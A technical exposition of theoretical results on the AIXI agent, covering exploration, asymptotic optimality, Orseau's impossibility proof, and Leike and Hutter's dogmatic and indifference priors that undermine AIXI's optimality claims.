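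The chance of 1/103 is far below the threshold of 0.091 for this discount factor, and the agent would have stopped after a much earlier failure too. A failed trial in cycle $m$ leaves a probability of $1/(m+3)$ that the action will start to give reward later. From cycle 8 onwards, that probability is too small to justify another attempt, so any failure ends exploration.

If the true starting date is 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from that cycle on. To be sure of discovering the change, it would have to keep checking forever, because no finite number of failures rules out a later date. In $\nu_\infty$, it would lose a reward of 0.5 with each check. The agent's prior determines how it weighs these two risks.

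AIXI's decision to stop exploring is part of its original plan. Its policy covers every possible history from the outset, including those in which its trials fail. Leike notes that reaching a history doesn't change what the agent planned to do there, as long as discounting gives the reward in each cycle a fixed weight.

Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, had already proved that AIXI stops exploring too soon in some computable environments. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop, because their theorems concern the dangers agents face if they never stop exploring.

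### Whether this solves the trade-off

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". At first, the agent is very uncertain about its environment, and it takes exploratory actions because reducing this uncertainty helps it get more reward in the long run. Once it is certain enough, it "naturally stops exploring".

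The Bayes-optimal strategies for slot machines, with which Hutter compared AIXI, already treated exploration this way. In 1979, the statistician John Gittins found a way to compute such a strategy from a single number for each arm. But in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter concedes that the existing results on AIXI are too weak to remove all doubts.

"Certain enough" can fall short of what most people would call certainty. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ refuses to try arm B even if it gives B a 9% chance of doubling its reward forever. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, gives a more exact condition: the agent stops exploring when the expected reward no longer justifies it. That depends on how far ahead the agent looks, what it believed at the start, and how much it has learned.

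Critics start from this dependence on the prior. Leike and Hutter agree that Bayesian agents make the trade-off "in the Bayes-optimal way", but they show that the amount of exploration this involves varies enormously from one universal prior to another. Under a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent expect disaster if it departs from a given policy, it may never explore at all. They trace the problem to discounting, which gives early rewards more weight, so the agent has to start exploiting before it has explored enough. At that stage it knows little and relies heavily on its prior, and it then explores too little to correct the prior's bias. On this view, AIXI has solved the trade-off only relative to its prior.

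The two sides differ over what a solution has to provide, not over any theorem. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and Orseau co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which states that AIXI is optimal on average under the universal prior, but not in every environment. For any given prior, AIXI's definition determines how much exploration is best, and no failure in a particular environment could refute that. But AIXI doesn't satisfy someone who wants an assurance that the agent will find the better arm if there is one.

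A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* defends the implicit solution and blames the prior instead. The commenter argues that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should without being forced to. Forced exploration may not help enough if the prior is bad, because the prior may contain environments that lead to disaster later and that no evidence from the exploration period can rule out. The commenter therefore sees little reason to force the agent to explore unless doing so would reliably turn some bad priors into good ones.

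This defence depends on what makes a prior good. In a casino whose records show that one machine in twenty has a paying arm B, the 5% is a fact about the casino, and a gambler with $\gamma = 0.9$ who never tries B is doing as well as anyone could without further information. AIXI has no such records, so its 5% would come from the lengths of programs on a universal machine that somebody chose. If that figure is too low, the agent will never pull the arm that would correct it.

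## Asymptotic optimality and the proof that AIXI misses it

Bayes-optimality is defined relative to an agent's own prior. A stricter test compares the agent with one that knows the true environment from the start. No learner can match such an agent immediately, because it needs time to find out what its actions do, but it might catch up eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) turned this idea into two definitions and investigated which agents can satisfy them.

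### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the agent's life goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Bigr) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

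If the environment or the policy involves chance, this must happen with probability one.

Both values start from the history the agent's own actions have produced. The gap is what the agent would gain by switching to the best policy now, so past losses don't count. An agent that has walked into an inescapable trap has a gap of zero, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter call this unfortunate, but think it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

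The weak form allows an agent to explore forever if it does so less and less often. Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, a risky one always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent tries the risky action in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and takes the safe action otherwise. Each trial lowers the agent's value by 0.05 in the cycle where it happens, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never settles at zero and the agent fails the strong test. But a single trial adds at most 0.5 to the sum of the gaps over all cycles. The average gap is therefore at most 0.005 after 1,000 cycles and ten trials, and at most 0.00001 after a million cycles and twenty trials.

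Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition looks somewhat arbitrary. One could instead require, for example, that the number of serious errors grow more slowly than the logarithm of the agent's age. They chose the weakest requirement that still made sense to them, and it turned out to be too strong for some ways of discounting. Leike also considers optimality *in mean*, which requires the expected gap to go to zero. A strongly optimal policy is also optimal in mean, but neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

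### Hutter's conjecture

In his book on AIXI, Hutter conjectured that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property in that class. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

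Orseau called the cause the "good enough effect". Once a Bayesian agent has stopped exploring because its current strategy seems good enough, it doesn't notice if the environment changes.

### The agent explores only finitely often

The earlier example of an agent that gives up on a risky action used a small class of environments with specially chosen weights. Orseau's theorem covers every prior that gives some weight to each computable environment. Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment $\mu$ in which exploring loses the agent more and more reward over time.

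The agent has a green and a red button. Green always gives a reward of 1/2. Red sends the agent down a corridor, where it gets no reward for $n$ cycles, and then back to the start. If the agent presses red in cycle $t$, the corridor is just long enough to contain all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor lasts 44 cycles for $t = 100$, 66 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 132 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

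Always pressing green is the best policy in $\mu$ and has a value of 1/2. Pressing red in cycle $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$, because the rewards after the corridor carry no more weight than that.

Now suppose that AIXI presses red infinitely often in $\mu$. By on-policy convergence, the value it expects from its own policy approaches the value it really gets:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 .$$

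The first term is $V^{*}_{\xi}$ because AIXI follows the best policy for $\xi$. In the cycles where AIXI presses red, the second term is at most $1/t$, so AIXI's estimate of how well it can do would have to approach zero in those cycles.

But the estimate can't sink that far, because AIXI could always press green instead. It knows that this would have a value of 1/2 if $\mu$ were the true environment. Since $\mu$ *is* the true environment and involves no chance, it predicted every percept with certainty, and its weight never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$. No other environment in the mixture can contribute less than zero. Therefore, whenever the agent is at the start,

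$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\,V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)}{2} .$$

The right-hand side is a fixed positive number, so the estimate cannot approach zero. This contradicts the assumption, so AIXI presses red only finitely often.

For example, if $\mu$ has a prior weight of 1/1,024, AIXI always expects at least 1/2,048 from its best policy. In cycle 4,096, pressing red has a true value of at most 1/4,096, so AIXI would press it only if it overestimated that value by at least 1/4,096. In later cycles, the overestimate would have to be larger, approaching 1/2,048. On-policy convergence rules out errors this large after some point.

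The corridor has to grow for this argument to work. If pressing red led to only one cycle without reward, pressing red would have a value of 0.45 in $\mu$, far above the minimum of 1/2,048. AIXI could then press red forever without contradiction.

### An environment that changes after the last trial

Let $t_0$ be a cycle after AIXI has pressed red for the last time and left the corridor. A second environment, $\nu$, behaves exactly like $\mu$ before cycle $t_0$, but from then on, every press of red gives a reward of 1. This environment is computable because a program for it needs only the rules of $\mu$ and the number $t_0$. Such a program exists even if nobody can work out $t_0$.

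AIXI has the same history in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ up to cycle $t_0$, so it presses green in $\nu$ too. It gets 1/2, just as it would in $\mu$. Its history is still the same, so it presses green again, and this continues forever. From $t_0$ on, always pressing red would have a value of 1, and AIXI's policy has a value of 1/2:

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \frac12 \qquad\text{for all } t\ge t_0 .$$

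The average gap also approaches 1/2, so AIXI fails the weak test as well as the strong one.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a fixed prior and a Bayes-optimal agent. The minimum of $w(\mu)/2$ exists because the agent sets the weight of $\mu$ once and afterwards changes it only by Bayes' rule. An agent that was not Bayes-optimal might press red even when it expected little reward from doing so, and the two inequalities would then not conflict.

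The counterexample requires a class that contains both $\mu$ and $\nu$. Any class that includes all computable environments contains both, whatever the value of $t_0$. Excluding environments that change their rules late in the agent's life would remove the counterexample, but then the agent could not learn about a shop that changes its prices after ten years.

Finally, the agent must discount its rewards. The corridor can be finite only because a finite number of cycles contains nearly all of the remaining weight. The weights must also be computable, since otherwise no program could determine the length of the corridor, but they don't have to be geometric. If the agent's horizon grows with age, the corridor grows with it, so looking further ahead doesn't make AIXI asymptotically optimal in this class.

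The proof doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine. This limits the defence that a Bayesian agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should. A different prior may change when AIXI makes its last trial, but no prior over this class makes it asymptotically optimal.

Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, described AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one". He took the result as evidence of how difficult universal reinforcement learning is. Whether an agent should be asymptotically optimal at all is a separate dispute.

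### Limits for other agents

Orseau's result raised the question of whether any agent could do better than AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter studied environments that are computable and involve no chance. They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount weights are computable.

The proof uses two actions, "up" with a reward of 1/2 and "down" with a reward of 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually come arbitrarily close to the value of always choosing "up". It may still choose "down" occasionally if its horizon grows, because a single "down" then lowers the value by less and less. But a run of "down" that covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight lowers the value by at least 1/8. So there must be some cycle $T$ after which the agent never makes such a run.

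Lattimore and Hutter then describe an environment that is the same up to $T$, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes the run, so its value stays at 1/2 or less. Always choosing "down" would have a value of at least 3/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would need to choose "down" only three times in a row to unlock the reward, and starting immediately would have a value of 0.81.

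To pass the strong test, the agent must thus stop exploring thoroughly, and the environment can then change without the agent finding out. Leike stresses that the theorem covers only deterministic policies. Agents that choose some actions at random can pass the test, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one that does so when its horizon is bounded.

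Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. If a program can calculate the agent's next action, an environment can run that program and give a reward of 0 for the predicted action and 1 for any other. The agent then gets 0 in every cycle, while a policy that always chose a different action would get 1. This argument doesn't apply to AIXI, because an environment that had to calculate AIXI's actions would not be computable.

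Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons to doubt that this matters much for real machines. The hostile environment is roughly as complex as the agent itself and is designed only to make it fail, while the world in general doesn't seem to be adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents, where each side might keep growing more complex to outwit the other. A computable agent might also succeed in a smaller but still extremely large class of environments, or it might use random numbers that no environment can predict. In practice, people usually care more about how an agent performs in the near future than in the limit.

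### Horizons that grow too fast

Lattimore and Hutter's third result concerns agents that look very far ahead. The weights are $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, so half of the remaining weight always lies between cycle $t$ and cycle $2t$. With these weights, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

Suppose "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, but a better reward may become available if the agent chooses "down" from some cycle $t$ to cycle $2t$. To check for it, an agent would have to spend cycles 1,000 to 2,000 on "down", and later perhaps cycles 10,000 to 20,000. By the time each run ends, it has taken up half of the agent's life. If the agent made infinitely many such runs and found nothing, its average value would repeatedly fall at least 1/64 below the best possible, and it would fail the weak test. If it made only finitely many, the better reward could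 require a run after the last one it made. Always choosing "down" would then have a value of at least 5/8, compared with at most 1/2 for the agent's policy.

Leike cites a more general theorem from Tor Lattimore's later doctoral thesis. If the effective horizon does not become small compared with the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. If it does, weak asymptotic optimality is attainable. The table shows how much effective horizons can differ, measuring each as the time that covers 99% of the remaining discount weight.

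| Discount weights | Horizon in cycle 10,000 | Horizon in cycle 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^t$ | 459 | 459 | Yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | about 940 | about 9,200 | Yes |
| $1/t^2$ | about 990,000 | about 99,000,000 | No |

### An agent that explores in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that passes the weak test in every computable deterministic environment with probability one. The agent uses a numbered list of all these environments and takes the first one that fits the whole history so far as its model of the world. It normally takes the best action according to this model.

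In each cycle $t$, the agent also has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of exploration. A burst lasts about $\log t$ cycles, during which the agent tosses a coin to choose between its two actions. With natural logarithms, the agent makes about 14 bursts in its first million cycles and spends roughly a hundred of those cycles exploring.

The agent's model eventually stops changing, because the agent moves only down the list, and only when an observation rules out its current model. It never moves past the true environment, which fits every history, but it may settle on a false model that comes earlier. Suppose it does, and that by acting on the false model the agent loses a substantial amount of value in a share of cycles that doesn't shrink to zero.

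The chance of $1/t$ falls slowly enough for infinitely many bursts to begin in those cycles where the agent loses reward. Because the bursts keep getting longer, they eventually cover the agent's whole effective horizon. If that horizon is $h$ cycles, the coin tosses in one burst match the best policy for the true environment throughout it with probability about $2^{-(h+1)}$. That policy earns much more than the model's policy, so following it would produce an observation that is impossible under the false model. The probability is tiny but stays the same for every later burst, so over infinitely many bursts the agent is certain to follow the best policy throughout the horizon at some point. It would then have dropped the false model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.

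The model the agent finally keeps may be false, but on average it leads to actions as good as the best. Exploration barely reduces the agent's performance in the long run, because the bursts take up a share of its life that shrinks toward zero.

Isolated random actions would not be enough. Leike gives an example in which a path to a higher reward may open at any time, but the agent can only find out whether it has opened by repeating an action that sacrifices reward for an entire effective horizon. An agent that never explores for that long will never find the path. With geometric discounting, the effective horizon is constant, so bursts of exploration that lengthen slowly will eventually be long enough. With discount weights of $1/t^2$, the bursts would have to grow in proportion to the agent's age, which would sacrifice too much reward.

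The guarantee also puts no useful limit on how long learning takes. Suppose the best reward lies behind a lock that opens after 20 particular presses in a row. Random presses would open it about once in a million attempts, and no single burst lasts 20 cycles until the agent has run for more than a hundred million cycles.

This agent is incomputable, like AIXI, because no program can always find the first environment that fits the history. Lattimore and Hutter expect the two to behave quite similarly if the list begins with the simplest environments. The main difference is that the burst agent never stops exploring.

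All the impossibility results still hold if we drop discounting and allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, as in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. However, the guarantee for the burst agent no longer holds.

### Self-optimising classes

AIXI's failure in the class of all computable environments leaves open how Bayesian agents do in smaller classes. In 2002, Hutter called a policy *self-optimising* in a class if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime increases. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for that class, whatever positive weights its prior gives the environments.

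The proof needs only the fact that the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimising policy. For any environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$w(\nu)\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu}\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}} w(\rho)\bigl(V^{*}_{\rho}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\rho}\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}} w(\rho)\bigl(V^{*}_{\rho}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\rho}\bigr) .$$

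The values are average rewards over the agent's lifetime. The first inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value, so the terms added to the sum can't be negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted shortfall. As the lifetime increases, the value of $\tilde\pi$ approaches the optimum in every environment, so the sum on the right goes to zero, and therefore so does the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in $\nu$.

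Convergence can be slow in environments with low prior weight. If $\nu$ has weight 1/1,000 and the weighted shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ is 0.0001, the Bayes-optimal policy may still fall short by up to 0.1 in $\nu$.

No policy is self-optimising in AIXI's full class. In one environment, pressing green in the first cycle leads to a reward of 1 forever, and pressing red leads to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. An agent that does well in one of these environments must do badly in the other, since it has to choose before it has any evidence.

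With discounting, the theorem is harder to state, and Leike writes that it has been "a source of great confusion". The discounted theorem requires a policy that does well after *any* history, including one produced by somebody else's actions. The burst agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments, but it does well only after histories that include its own exploration. Its optimality therefore doesn't imply that the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is also weakly asymptotically optimal, and so doesn't contradict AIXI's failure. Lattimore and Hutter note that the burst agent must be allowed to choose its own actions.

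Leike gives a version that makes the role of the history explicit. Suppose that some exploring policy has produced the history, and that from there other policies can approach the best possible value in every environment of the class. A Bayes-optimal agent that takes over will then approach the best possible value in the true environment too. The agent can learn from enough exploration, but it may not do this exploration itself. In the earlier slot machine example, an agent that gave arm B a 5% chance of paying never tried it. If somebody else had pulled arm B once and received the reward, the same agent would have seen this in its history and pulled B from then on.

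An agent that explores with another policy first can't tell when it has learned enough to switch to AIXI. It would have to compare its own value with the best possible value in the true environment, which it doesn't know.

### Ergodic environments and a growing horizon

The self-optimising theorem implies that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that its class contains only such processes and each has finitely many states. An agent can learn any such environment to any desired accuracy in a fixed number of cycles, wherever it starts. Leike explains that this meets the theorem's condition because a policy can ignore the past, explore from scratch, and then exploit what it has found. This works after any history, including the one the Bayesian agent has produced itself.

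An agent that starts exploring again from scratch can approach the best possible value only if exploring takes up a smaller and smaller share of the remaining discount weight the later it starts. Suppose that exploring takes 500 cycles. With weights of $1/t^2$, these cycles hold about 4.8% of the remaining weight for an agent in cycle 10,000, and only 0.05% in cycle 1,000,000. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, they always hold 99.3%, so the agent would lose nearly all its future value by starting again. Leike notes that if the horizon is bounded, a bad prior can stop a Bayesian agent from learning to act optimally even in this class.

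With the same weights of $1/t^2$, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, because an environment in that class can require a trial as long as the agent's horizon, however long the horizon has grown. In an ergodic environment with finitely many states, the amount of exploration needed stays fixed, and the horizon eventually becomes much longer than that exploration takes.

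The theorem restricts which environments the agent considers possible, as well as the one it is in. AIXI could be in a safe ergodic environment and still avoid an unfamiliar action, because its class also contains environments where that action leads into a trap.

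## How a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring

Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring under every universal prior, but with some priors it never explores at all. At the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory, Leike and Hutter presented results they described as "entirely negative". They constructed priors that meet every formal requirement for AIXI but make the agent follow almost any policy, including very bad ones.

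The main construction relies on a fact about mixtures. Suppose $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any environment in the class. If we keep a positive fraction of $\xi$ and give some or all of the remaining weight to $\rho$, the result is another universal mixture, because every environment still has positive weight. Somebody choosing the prior can therefore favour one environment as strongly as they like, and the agent still counts as AIXI.

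### Building a dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press green", Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that punishes every departure from $\pi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ returns each percept with the probability that $\xi$ gives it. From the first cycle in which the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, because a program can approximate $\xi$ from below and check the agent's actions against $\pi$.

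The *dogmatic prior* gives most of the weight to $\nu$:

$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac12\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so after rescaling, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 0.990 and the original mixture 0.0099.

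Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and that $\xi$ puts the value of continuing to follow it above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter prove that the only optimal action under $\xi'$ is then the one $\pi$ prescribes. They compare two values:

$$\text{obeying} \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_{\xi} \;>\; \varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

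The first holds because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions for an agent that follows $\pi$, so mixing them doesn't change the value of $\pi$. The second holds because departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in any other environment. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, departing is worth at most 0.0099.

Suppose green always pays 0.3, and the original mixture puts the value of switching to red at 0.8. The two priors lead to opposite choices:

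| Prior | Belief in the punishing environment | Value of always pressing green | Value of switching to red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi$ | negligible | 0.3 | 0.8 | red |
| $\xi'$ | 0.990 | 0.3 | 0.008 | green |

A more patient agent would do the same. In the earlier slot machine example, raising the discount factor made the agent more willing to try the second arm, because a failed trial lost it only one cycle's reward, while a success would increase its reward in every later cycle. Here the agent expects a failed trial to end all future reward as well. The limit of 0.0099 is therefore the same for every discount factor.

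### Why obedience produces no evidence

The agent would need evidence against $\nu$ to change its mind. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between $\nu$ and $\xi$ by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the percepts so far. While the agent obeys, that ratio is exactly 1:

$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\xi\mid h)} \;=\; \frac{1/2}{\varepsilon/2}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)} \;=\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon} .$$

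The agent assigns probability 0.990 to the punishing environment at the start and still does after a billion presses of green. In that time, it learns to predict very accurately what happens when it presses green.

If the agent pressed red once and received any reward at all, or any observation other than the blank one, the weight on $\nu$ would drop to zero, because $\nu$ gave such a percept no probability. The agent would then behave as it would have done under $\xi$. But it never presses red, because it is almost certain that doing so would be a disaster.

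A standard answer to worries about the choice of prior in prediction is that different Solomonoff priors converge as more data come in (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). *Realism about the external world* (2026) adds that the priors of any two universal machines stay within constant factors of each other, which is why theorists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. The dogmatic prior meets this condition too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\xi'$ never gives a sequence of percepts less than 1/200 of the probability that $\xi$ gives it. A factor of 200 would add less than eight to the limit on the number of errors made in predicting a fixed computable sequence, but it can determine what an agent does for the rest of its life.

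The agent stops obeying only if it expects almost no reward from obeying. If green stopped giving rewards, and the expected value of pressing it fell below 0.01, the agent would have little to lose and might try red. Getting it to try red by withholding rewards would mean keeping them close to zero for long enough to convince the agent that they would stay there. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the rewards would have to be even closer to zero. Telling the agent to ignore very small probabilities wouldn't help, because it considers the punishment 99% likely.

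### Loops, slot machines and sequence prediction

Orseau's counterexample was an environment that changes after the agent has stopped exploring. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI succeeds in simpler environments, and showed that this can't be guaranteed without further assumptions about the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. For any computable policy whose rewards stay above a positive constant, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow it.

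With two slot machines, AIXI may therefore stay forever with one that pays once in fifty pulls on average, even though the other pays every time. In a Markov decision process, it may get stuck in any loop with some expected reward. For example, a robot may keep walking back and forth between two rooms because it finds a coin on every tenth trip.

The result for sequence prediction is more surprising, since AIXI is built on a theory of prediction. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average of 1/3, which is far above a small $\varepsilon$. Under a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, compared with half for tossing a coin.

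An agent that always looks one cycle ahead does succeed at this task. Leike and Hutter comment that it is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. When it reaches a bit that the policy will get wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying, and it ignores later cycles. It therefore tries the other bit, gets its reward, and learns that the punishment was not real. An agent with a longer horizon obeys because it anticipates the reward for the next correct bit.

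The problem affects Bayesian agents whose class contains environments that can punish in this way and whose prior weights can be set freely. An agent whose class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes is safe if its horizon grows without limit. No environment in that class can take away all reward forever, so the prior can't give weight to one that does.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can closely imitate any computable policy in every environment, even in one where the policy earns nothing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and we want the two to differ in value by less than 0.01 at the start. AIXI then only needs to copy the policy for the first 44 cycles, which hold more than 99% of the weight. After any history, $\xi$ gives some weight to environments where the policy will do well, and so gives the policy a value above zero. Because there are only finitely many histories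 of 44 cycles, we can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the lowest of these values. It may have to be extremely small, because with two possible percepts per cycle there are about 18 trillion such histories.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy doesn't have to be computable. Its actions over that lifetime fit into a finite table, so for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy exactly.

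### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter describe another bad prior, the *indifference prior*, for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. It gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

Suppose there are two actions, green and red. On the machine that defines this prior, every program consists of an $m$-bit key followed by an ordinary program. If bit $k$ of the key is 1, the machine swaps green and red in cycle $k$ before passing the action to the ordinary program. All keys have the same length, so they have the same weight.

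Take a lifetime of two cycles and the ordinary program "red pays 1, green pays 0". The table shows the rewards that two different plans would bring under each key:

| Key | Rewards for red, red | Rewards for green, green |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each plan produces the same four pairs of rewards with the same probabilities, and so would red followed by green. Learning from the first reward doesn't help either. If the agent presses red and receives a reward, it learns that the first bit of the key is 0, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so red and green remain equally good in the second cycle.

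The same is true for every ordinary program, and therefore for the whole mixture. All policies have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule. If that rule is "choose green", AIXI presses green at every step.

This prior works only for a lifetime fixed in advance. If the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles on the same machine, the keys run out and its actions start to matter. Solomonoff's predictor eventually recovers from a badly chosen machine, but this agent's lifetime ends before it can recover.

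### How unintelligent AIXI can be

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score if the score and the agent use the same universal mixture. Leike and Hutter examine what happens when the two mixtures differ.

An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score under $\xi$. That agent is incomputable, but we could make a table of its actions after every possible history in the first 44 cycles and choose arbitrary actions after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the resulting policy is computable and scores less than 0.01 above the minimum. If AIXI has a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, it follows the table for 44 cycles, so its score is less than 0.02 above the minimum. Longer tables bring its score as close to the minimum as we like.

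One can also keep AIXI's prior $\xi$ fixed and choose the weights in the score so that AIXI does badly. Suppose AIXI's first action under $\xi$ is to press green. Consider an environment in which pressing green first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to 1 forever. If the score gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and $\xi$ the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with red scores at least 0.999.

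A suitable choice of prior can also make any computable policy appear highly intelligent. For example, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the score uses a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective, and that balanced Pareto optimality is too, because a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximum score. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, because any conclusion drawn from it about a policy depends on the choice of machine.

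### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Ordinary Pareto optimality avoids this problem because it doesn't use weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose that policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. They must then act differently after some history that both could produce. Let $h'$ be the first such history, and suppose that $\pi$ presses red next while $\tilde\pi$ presses green. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$. This environment first returns the percepts in $h'$, whatever the agent does. If the agent then presses red, it receives a reward of 1 forever, and if it presses anything else, 0 forever.

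Both policies earn the same rewards until the end of $h'$, and from then on $\pi$ earns 1 in every cycle while $\tilde\pi$ earns nothing. If they first differ in cycle 11 and the discount factor is 0.9, $\pi$ is ahead by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. This contradicts the claim that $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well everywhere.

The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only needs a finite list of percepts and one action. For every policy and every rival, there is a buddy environment where the policy does better than the rival, so even a policy that always picks the action most likely to hurt it is Pareto optimal. Buddy environments need only finitely many internal states, so the same proof works for classes of environments much smaller than AIXI's.

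No policy is self-optimising in AIXI's class of environments, and AIXI is not asymptotically optimal there. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

### Are these machines unnatural?

One objection is that somebody had to design these priors to make AIXI fail. Commenters on a post about the result on the online forum LessWrong suspected that an ordinary programming language, chosen without this aim, would not cause the problem. The post's author agreed but pointed out that this was not a proof. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of a bad choice.

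Leike and Hutter accept that the machines behind their priors should count as unnatural. The difficulty is to find a general rule that excludes them. One idea is to pick a reference machine $U$ and accept another machine $U'$ only if each can run the other's programs with a short translator. This should prevent anyone from giving very short programs to strange environments. Leike and Hutter give upper limits for the lengths of these translators:

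| Prior | Extra bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic about $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

The rule works well against the indifference prior. For a lifetime of a million cycles, the limit in the last column is a million bits, because every program on $U'$ must start with a key of that length.

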